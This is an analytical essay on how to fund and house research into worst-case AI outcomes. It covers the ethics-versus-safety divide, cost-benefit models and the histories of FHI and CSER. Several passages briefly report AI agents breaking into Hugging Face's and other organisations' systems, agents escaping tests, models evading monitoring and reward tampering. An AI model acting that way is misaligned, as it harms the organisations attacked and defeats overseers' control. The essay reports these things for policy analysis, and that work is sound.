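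To find such a loss, a researcher would need records of each funder's grants over several years and of the applications it turned down. A donor who cares only about human survival might never have paid for work on wage theft, so closing an extinction institute wouldn't free that donor's money for it. But when a government research council has a fixed AI budget, every grant it makes leaves less for other applicants. Extinction research could also take money from a field outside AI. *AI could possibly end humanity*, by Broad and Metz, reports that Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, worries far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping from one.

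Counting papers can't settle the question either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. These similar totals don't mean the fields are equally large, because the ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, while the safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't study funding, though they suspect it may be a main cause of hostility between the fields.

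Swoboda and colleagues offer a few cases in response to the objection that extinction risk takes lawmakers' time away from present harms. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing partly that it overlooked smaller models that might do as much damage. President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, covered bias, fraud and job losses. The British government's 2023 AI summit did emphasise existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues find that natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than air pollution. The cases show that governments can deal with present and future dangers together, but they are too few, and too clearly chosen to answer the objection, to show how often governments neglect one for the other.

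### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics again called extinction warnings hype in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who issue such warnings are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Lennard added in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves data centres and AI weapons out of the discussion.

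An opinion article from that April, The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, suggests how fear could sell a product. Studies since the 1940s have found that an argument can be more persuasive when the speaker admits its weaknesses. A warning about a product's dangers may also advertise its power. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as supposedly too dangerous, then released it without the feared harm. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a few vetted companies while preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, so that warning had substance, though it may also have helped Anthropic commercially.

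The reply is that warnings like Coxon's are terrible marketing. According to Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, politicians have used them to call for hearings and pauses when OpenAI and Anthropic must grow quickly to justify their valuations. Restricting a model also means turning customers away. But much of this harm to business was still only threatened when Big Technology made the argument, and Seymour's article claims that the warnings haven't hurt business. A slowdown that applied to every company could even protect the leaders from new competitors.

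It matters who gives the warning. A chief executive can use one to raise money, while an employee who resigns over safety gives up a job, although Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can gain book deals and posts at campaign groups. In 2024 former OpenAI insiders complained to the US securities regulator that the company's agreements kept staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities. If they were right, OpenAI was suppressing its employees' warnings rather than using them for publicity.

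Like *Nature*'s editors, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questioned the executives' sincerity. It argued that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. They didn't, but an executive could still sincerely believe that the danger is some years away, or that stopping alone would leave the work to a less careful rival, though both beliefs are convenient for someone who wants to keep building.

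Critics also dispute the descriptions of the July attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* objects to calling the programs "agents" that used a "message board", because such words exaggerate what the technology can do and distract from the people who set up the test badly. Those people deserve scrutiny, but the software broke into another company's systems whatever anyone calls it, which makes it harder to dismiss rogue machines as pure fantasy, as Hanna and Bender did.

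A company may benefit from a true warning, so its motive to exaggerate doesn't show that the danger is unreal. But that motive is a reason for a new institute to check the company's claims independently before using them as evidence.

### How far apart the two fields are

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, one of whom also works at Google DeepMind, measured how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat the other field's concerns. They had a language model score the full text of each available paper for how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mostly set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them while engaging with their disagreements, and 32 confronted the other field. Confrontation was rare in both fields, but about four times as common in ethics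 papers (1.48 per cent) as in safety papers (0.34 per cent).

The term "disengaged" may sound more hostile than it should. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from irrelevance. For example, racial bias in hiring has little relevance to a paper on how a robot explores a room.

The classification also involved a good deal of judgement. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't an independent check.

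AI ethics and AI safety researchers study many of the same problems, including models whose workings nobody can explain, benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, secrecy about training data, malicious use and weak governance. Ethics researchers do most of the research on racial disparities and automated decisions that people can't appeal, while safety researchers do most of the research on self-improving systems and systems that tamper with their own reward signals.

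Researchers who work separately can make mistakes. Some methods for reducing toxic output have made language models biased against marginalised groups, so a team that tested only for toxicity would have counted a harmful change as a success.

### What a founder can do

Some work reduces both present and future dangers, as Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). Incident reporting is a good example. If companies had to report serious failures to an outside body, its records could cover both a benefits system that wrongly rejects claims and an AI agent that escapes from a test. Investigators could then see whether the failures had common causes, such as poor monitoring or a rushed release.

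Audits can serve both purposes too. An auditor with access to a model and its training records could test it for discrimination and for attempts to evade monitoring. The disclosure laws that Gebru and Bender want would make both tests easier. Few ethics researchers have taken this opportunity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at papers that connect the two fields and found that 13 of 38 safety papers addressed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, but only 1 of 21 ethics papers did. A founder could hire ethics researchers to lead such projects and give them control over part of the budget, instead of adding one to an advisory board.

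Joint projects won't cover everything. Research on whether survivors could rebuild after a collapse does little for someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm. An institute for worst-case outcomes may reasonably do such research anyway, but it should tell its funders how much of their money goes to it and what else that money could have paid for.

A funder can also look for signs that an institute has become one-sided. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and knew the early extinction-risk community at Oxford, told Broad and Metz that too many of its thinkers "interpret all events in light of this story". An institute with that habit will treat every incident as confirmation of the story, so a funder should ask when it last published a result that made catastrophe look less likely. Other bad signs are repeating a company's warnings without checking them, ignoring evidence about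 present harms that bears on the institute's own work, and choosing projects without involving anyone from the groups AI already affects. The most serious sign would be supporting rules for hypothetical future models while opposing, or never mentioning, rules that would cost the institute's corporate donors money today.

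## How much the study is worth paying for

A study of worst-case AI outcomes is worth money only if it could change what somebody does. A funder finds the study's value of information by comparing the best choice available without the study to the best choice available with it.

### What a study adds to a decision

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units (a unit could be a billion dollars), and a safeguard costing 20 would remove the risk entirely. A government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the catastrophe has a probability of 10 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that it can't happen at all. The expected cost of doing nothing is therefore 10% × 10% × 1,000 = 10, which is less than the cost of the safeguard, so the government does nothing.

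Now suppose a study lets researchers find out for certain which case is true. Nine times in ten they find no danger, and the government spends nothing. One time in ten they find the danger, and the government pays 20 for the safeguard because the alternative is an expected loss of 100. The average cost is 10% × 20 = 2, which is 8 less than before, so the government should pay up to 8 for the study.

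Real research is less reliable. If the researchers would detect a real danger only half the time but never raise a false alarm, the government would buy the safeguard in 5 per cent of cases, which adds 1 to the average cost, and miss the danger in another 5 per cent, which adds 5. The total is 6, compared with 10 without the study, so the study is worth 4.

False alarms reduce the study's value further. Let f be the share of harmless cases in which the researchers report danger. Harmless cases are 90 per cent of the total and each false alarm wastes 20, so the study is worth 4 − 18f. If f is 10 per cent, the study is worth 2.2, even though nearly two-thirds of the alarms are false. If f is about 22 per cent, it is worth nothing. Above that, a government that knew the error rate would ignore the alarms. If it acted on all of them, it would do worse than if it had never paid for the study,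 even though some of the alarms were right. With f at 30 per cent, for example, it would lose 11.4 on average instead of 10.

The study's value also depends on how likely the government already thinks the dangerous case is. If the government gave it only a 1 per cent chance, the perfect study would be worth 0.8. At 20 per cent it would be worth 16, its maximum in this example. At 100 per cent it would be worth nothing, because the government should buy the safeguard without it. Someone already convinced of the danger has little reason to pay for another estimate of it, but may have good reason to pay for research on better safeguards.

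All of this assumes that somebody acts on the result. If officials would heed a correct warning only a quarter of the time, the perfect study would be worth 2 instead of 8. The Thiokol engineers' warning about *Challenger* was correct but had no value in this sense, because their managers overruled it.

### What governments pay to prevent a death

To turn such units into money, US agencies use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay 1,420 dollars to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay 14.2 million dollars to prevent one expected death. US agencies infer the figure mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people in surveys. The benefit of a safety measure is then:

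benefit = population × value of a statistical life × reduction in each person's risk of death

At 10 million dollars a life, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death for 330 million Americans is worth 3.3 billion dollars. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, gives a higher value of 14.2 million dollars for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. At that value, the same reduction is worth about 4.7 billion dollars.

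Economists argue about these values. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the adult figure for children, the economist Kip Viscusi told it that its approach had "no sound rationale", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The figure is also hard to apply to large risks, because it comes mostly from people's choices about small ones. A 1 per cent risk is a hundred times larger than the one in the example above, and multiplying up implies that the average American would pay 142,000 dollars to avoid it, more than most people earn in a year.

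A funder can also use the formula to find the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a budget. An institute that costs 50 million dollars a year would justify its cost if each year's work cut every American's risk of death by about 1 in 94 million. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and almost any proposal would meet the threshold if someone guessed its effect slightly optimistically. The formula can show that a budget isn't absurd, but it is a poor way to choose between two institutes.

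### A package of safeguards for 400 billion dollars

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than most definitions use. They expect the package to cost the US government less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

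With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range for 2021, for a total benefit of $1.27 trillion. They treat all of the benefit as arriving after ten years and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which reduces it to $646 billion. The package passes even if they count only Americans alive today. At the current official value of $14.2 million a life, the discounted benefit would be about $1.3 trillion.

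The 0.1-point figure is the weakest. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like this one in 2025, differing only in the things people are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and say that a full defence wouldn't fit in their chapter. This is a judgement, and on their most cautious calculation the package would cost more than it was worth if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefit more than five times as large as it needs to be.

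The result is also less relevant to AI than it seems. Of the roughly 320 billion dollars of spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about 300 billion is for biological threats, including vaccines and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get up to 10 billion. Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic measures without forecasting anything unprecedented, because a pandemic as bad as Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, comes about once a century. There is no similar record for AI. On their cautious assumptions, the AI money would need to lower the risk of global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself, and readers have to judge for themselves whether it would.

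### Jones's model of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates the best share of national income to spend on the risk from AI. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount.

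In his model, people choose between consuming their income and spending some of it to reduce a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a fixed period. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, δ is the extinction risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones first tries values he considers low. He values a life at 10 million dollars, about 180 times an American's annual consumption, and sets δ at 1 per cent and η at 0.01. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending should be a little under 2 per cent of GDP.

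The full model needs more assumptions. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent and arrives after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and spending the same again would eliminate half of what was left. Future generations count for nothing. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

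| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth 5 million dollars | 8.3 |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
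| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, as in the 80 per cent row, because less money does the job.

The best budget is zero in some cases, despite the large figures in the table. Jones derives an approximate test that multiplies the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate by the number of years available and by the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, the best budget is zero. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and people would do better to consume the money. They would also do better to consume it if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

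Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose. For example, nobody has measured what share of the risk money can remove, so he treated every value from none to all as equally likely. The 65 per cent therefore isn't the probability that spending 1 per cent of GDP is worthwhile. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

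His "spending" covers anything that reduces the risk. Research would be only part of it, alongside measures such as secure computer systems or stockpiles of protective equipment, so even someone who accepted the 8.1 per cent figure couldn't use it as a research budget.

### How much money and how many people there are now

One per cent of US GDP is about 280 billion dollars a year. Spending on AI safety is far lower but growing quickly. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as updated on 1 November, gave about 566 million dollars in 2025 and expect to give about 1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are sums of the bulletin's figures, many of which are estimates, and they count some money twice because funders give through one another. The 2026 total includes 250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't published a list of its AI grants, and 200 million based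 on a target that Longview Philanthropy has since removed from its website.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funders. It committed 168 million dollars to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on track for more than a billion in 2026. Manifund gives a higher figure for 2025, 409 million, because it adds up the public grants of two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

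Neither source includes what governments or AI companies spend on their own safety research. Both include spending on training courses and other efforts to bring people into the field, so the amount spent on studying worst-case outcomes must be smaller, but no reliable figure exists.

The number of people working on AI safety is also uncertain. A rough count in September 2025 found the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff at organisations in the field, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The count included safety teams at some AI companies and staff at government institutes. It missed many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations and included some people who spend much of their time on other subjects.

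AI companies spend far more on making their systems more capable than on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column, estimated that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" by comparison. This imbalance doesn't show how much safety research would be worth buying, just as the price of a house doesn't show how many smoke alarms its owner should buy.

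Whether the field is short of money depends on the benchmark. Jones's 1 per cent is about 150 times what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026. But Shulman and Thornley's 10 billion dollars for AI over a decade is 1 billion a year, and private donors alone now expect to give more than that.

### Weak points in the estimates

If donations more than triple in a year, the number of experienced researchers can't grow as fast. Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its impact is its own staff's time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It approved an initial 10 million dollars for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after their first conversation. A well-known founder may therefore find it easier to raise money than to hire colleagues. If a new institute hires 20 researchers from existing ones, the world gains only the difference between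 their new work and their old work. Jones's model assumes that money can always buy some additional safety, though with diminishing returns.

It also assumes that spending never increases the risk. Some safety research might, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Companies may then release more powerful systems sooner. In Jones's results, when the danger arrives after five years instead of ten, the best policy leaves a risk of 0.78 per cent instead of 0.67, which removes a third of the benefit even though people spend more each year. Jones also cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting the opposite, that faster growth could help by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner. A funder can reduce the problem by preferring work that developers can't easily turn into a better product, such as tests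 for dangerous abilities, though these tests can also help developers find out what to improve.

The weight given to future people makes the largest difference. If Jones counts one future generation the size of the present population, and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, the best budget nearly doubles, to 29.5 per cent of GDP. Counting every generation that might ever live would justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley therefore advise governments not to base policy on the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They think that premise could lead a government to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, which voters would never accept. In their view, policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

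Shulman and Thornley's approach weakens the case for studying extinction in particular. If only living people count, a disaster that kills 5 billion of 9 billion is more than half as bad as one that kills everyone, and a refuge that lets a few thousand survivors rebuild is worth very little. They suggest that governments should spend on refuges only as much as present citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. An institute that studies recovery from collapse will therefore find it hard to justify its budget by official methods and should make the moral argument openly.

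Discounting also matters when the danger is distant. A benefit of 1 billion dollars in 50 years is worth about 370 million today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, but only 34 million at 7 per cent. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies have used both rates.

### A budget for one institute

These methods work best when a funder applies them to a particular decision. For example, a proposed institute might cost 30 million dollars over five years. The funder might guess that the institute's work has a 1 in 100 chance of leading a company or regulator to fix a problem they would otherwise have missed, and that the fix would cut each American's risk of death by one in a million. That fix would be worth 4.7 billion dollars, so the expected benefit is 47 million, which is more than the institute would cost. But if half of the work would have happened anyway, the benefit falls to about 23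 million and the institute isn't worth funding, unless the funder also counts lives saved abroad.

The funder can't know the 1 in 100 figure in advance, but it could commit to only the first year, at 6 million, and ask the institute to name the decisions its research might change, who would make them and when. At the end of the year, the funder could ask those people whether the research had affected their decisions, and use their answers to revise its guess before paying for a second year.

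## Universities, non-profits and AI companies as hosts

The institution that hosts researchers employs them and holds their money, so it influences which questions they study, which AI models they can examine and who hears about their findings. Apart from governments, which run their own institutes, the usual hosts are universities, non-profits and AI companies. The entries below describe typical cases, and individual hosts can be better or worse.

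| Criterion | University | Non-profit | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose questions | High if the money is unrestricted, though careers depend on academic journals | High, as long as donors agree | Limited to what the company wants to know |
| Access to models | Public models, and more if a company allows it | Public models, and more if a company allows it | Unreleased models, training records, users' conversations |
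| Stability | The university will last, but an institute inside it may not | Depends on the next grant | Managers can close a team at any time |
| Independence from AI companies | High, unless they pay for the work | High to low, depending on donors and partners | None |
| Reach to decision-makers | A respected name helps, but procedures are slow | Good if it hires people for that purpose | Direct inside the company, less trusted outside it |

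### The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, and the institute lasted nineteen years. Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough adds interviews with former staff in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

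At first FHI had three paid researchers besides Bostrom and very little unrestricted money. It took part in a European Union project on human enhancement. Between 2013 and 2016 it received £900,000 from Amlin, a reinsurance company, to study what happens when a whole industry relies on the same imperfect catastrophe models. Sandberg admits that some of the early research may have served the grants more than the mission. Oxford left the researchers fairly free to choose their subjects, but they still had to find funding for them.

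The university did give FHI's researchers time to develop their work. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when many AI developers doubted that the subject was scientific. Its staff later ran experiments too. Owain Evans and two junior colleagues helped create a test of whether language models give truthful answers, and Ough reports that major developers still use it.

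FHI also reached people in power. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, and several of his colleagues spoke to the British parliament. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted the FHI philosopher Toby Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

Coefficient Giving gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 gift was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. FHI grew to about 40 staff, most of them not philosophers, and became larger than the faculty. Yet it left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent, because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped most hiring.

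Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty cared about papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. The two also worked at different speeds. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, an FHI administrator had to read and write 308 emails before FHI could use the money. The faculty had complaints too. FHI staff travelled without risk assessments, used Gmail instead of the university's system, and once left the faculty paying monthly charges for a guest's forgotten SIM card.

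In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Around then Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the university's procedures made the grant too hard to accept, so the expansion never happened. In 2021 FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left to become an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and other researchers left too. In 2022 the institute lost the ability to update its website.

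In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to release a 1996 email in which Bostrom had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He published the email himself with an apology. Oxford suspended him and barred him from contacting his colleagues while it investigated. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

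Senior staff meanwhile tried to save FHI. They considered hiring a chief executive to run it under Bostrom's research leadership, moving it to a college or the physics faculty, and leaving Oxford, but none of these plans worked out. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher learned of the closure the following March from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

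### Explanations for the closure

Oxford has never given a specific public reason for closing the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that the university had told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute and had denied any connection with the email. FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Bostrom called the closure "a death by bureaucracy" in a statement quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*.

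The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't have caused it, though it may have made FHI harder to rescue. FHI hadn't run out of money either.

Sandberg writes that FHI put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty, repeatedly misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

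Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty on FHI's behalf for four years and later helped set up the Cambridge centre, was harsher. In the discussion under Pablo's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a forum post about Sandberg's report, he said the breakdown had not been one-sided. He guessed that Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship had contributed most to the outcome. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left before the freeze, so he didn't see the later years himself.

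Owen Cotton-Barratt ran FHI's programme for young researchers until August 2021. His resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and for putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thinks this set the institute back by about a year.

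FHI's working culture also harmed some of its staff. Tanya Singh, who held several senior administrative jobs there, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Bostrom called the administrators' efforts heroic. Carrick Flynn, who handled the 308 emails, wrote in the forum discussion that such sacrifices later had terrible consequences for people's health, families and careers. Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that the institute praised people for working absurdly long hours instead of fixing the cause.

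Most FHI researchers had contracts of two or three years, and only about 30 per cent received an offer to stay longer. Sandberg defends this practice, saying that Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone and that short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people. The philosopher Richard Y. Chappell replied that they also keep out experienced academics, especially those with families, who won't give up a permanent post for a temporary one. Short contracts could also discourage dissent, since a researcher who needs a renewal has a reason not to contradict the director. Sandberg later wrote that FHI may have developed a shared picture of the future that needed to be challenged more often.

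Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, so outsiders can't tell how much of the faculty's conduct was reasonable caution about a careless institute and how much was hostility.

Conventional research and a well-known university aren't enough to keep an institute open. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford body concerned with humanity's long-term future, had researchers who published in leading philosophy and economics journals. In November 2024 Ough noted that it had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, and he described it as easier for academics to understand. It closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, without giving a reason in its closing statement. The closure may have had nothing to do with the faculty.

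### The Cambridge centre

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk grew more slowly. Martin Rees, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set it up in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers didn't start until September 2015. Its *About us* page lists fourteen full-time staff, about a third as many as the Future of Humanity Institute had at its peak.

Since 2023 the centre has belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also contains two centres for AI research. One of these studies automated warfare and discrimination by AI, among other subjects, according to the institute's *Our Research*. People who study extinction therefore share an institute with people who study harms that AI already causes. The institute was also built for several disciplines, whereas FHI's computer scientists and biologists had to follow the rules of a philosophy faculty.

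The centre also teaches. In 2026 it was recruiting a lecturer to help design, teach and examine a new master's degree in global risk and resilience, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*. Teaching takes time from research, but it gives the university an ordinary reason to keep the centre, because closing it would leave students without a course.

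The centre still depends on temporary money. The new lecturer's post is funded for three years initially. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote in the grant notice *University of Cambridge* that its support had enabled the centre to fund its director's post for five years. Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity now lists Sonja Amadae as director.

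Cambridge's arrangement looks safer than Oxford's, but it has had less time to fail. The Cambridge centre is fourteen years old, and the freeze at FHI didn't begin until FHI was fifteen.

### What non-profits produce

An independent non-profit can hire quickly and publish when it likes. FHI's AI governance team left Oxford to form one and escape the faculty's restrictions. Sandberg reports that the team has since had great success, but it had to do without the university's name and administrative services. An independent non-profit also has no parent institution to pay salaries if donors lose interest.

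The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley spent many years on mathematical research before it turned mainly to public persuasion. In 2025 two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A frontier developer could hardly take that position officially. But an institute so committed to one conclusion would find it awkward to publish evidence against it.

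A 2017 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American group, found 45 projects across 30 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. A small staff could do this work without access to any company's models, and readers could check much of the list against public documents.

The Center for AI Safety, which released the 2023 extinction statement, wants to influence officials as well as the public. In 2025 its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote a paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argued that any state seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI projects, and that this threat could deter a race, much as nuclear weapons deter war. Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* praised the paper as a rare serious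 treatment of the subject but doubted that such deterrence would be as stable as the nuclear kind. A country may not be able to see a rival's progress in AI as clearly as it can see an incoming missile.

The Center for AI Safety has since created the Frontier Security Institute, which supplies research to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. In *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president*, the center describes the institute's purpose as helping them "acquire, govern, and utilize frontier AI". This should give the center good access to decision-makers, but it could also make it harder for the center to tell them that a system is too dangerous to buy. The center also appointed a president from an AI company, which gives outsiders another reason to ask how independent it is.

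RAND is also a non-profit, but it is much older and larger, and the US government is its main customer. In 2024 its researchers published a report on how to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They described 38 methods of attack and proposed five levels of security. A company could use that report to improve its defences even if its managers thought extinction was impossible.

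The newest of these bodies is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman announced in September 2026. In July he had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and said he would join OpenAI. He told the Toronto Star that the best place for him to study safety was inside a machine-learning laboratory, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. He instead founded the non-profit with Andrew Critch, a researcher from Berkeley. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, reports that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists, is still seeking donors beyond Coefficient Giving, and will work with OpenAI and other developers.

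*Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI's risks. It will have no parent organisation, but it plans to hold seminars, working groups and guest lectures, as university mathematics departments do. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027, so it has no results to judge yet.

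The institute will skip journal review when necessary and publish lecture notes or blog posts, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman regards the work as a race against AI's growing abilities, and a paper that waits a year for reviewers may describe models nobody uses any more. Skipping review also does less damage in mathematics than in most fields, because other mathematicians can check a proof wherever it appears. But a correct proof can rest on assumptions that real AI systems don't meet. The institute will need critics who know how companies build and train models to catch such assumptions, and it could pay some of them to publish their objections alongside its results.

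### What researchers inside companies can see

An AI company's own researchers can test a model months before its release and compare versions saved during training. They can switch off the model's safeguards to see how it behaves without them, read the full records of what the company's agents did, and search users' conversations for signs of misuse. Outsiders usually get access only to the released model. When AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026, the victims could study the damage, but the most detailed records of the agents' behaviour belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic.

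OpenAI's Superalignment team used such access to run an experiment that university researchers couldn't have run, because OpenAI didn't let them retrain GPT-4 in the way it required. The company set up the team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. That December, the team published the experiment, in which it trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, that stood in for human supervisors. GPT-4 learned to perform better than the weaker model, though usually not as well as it could have with correct answers.

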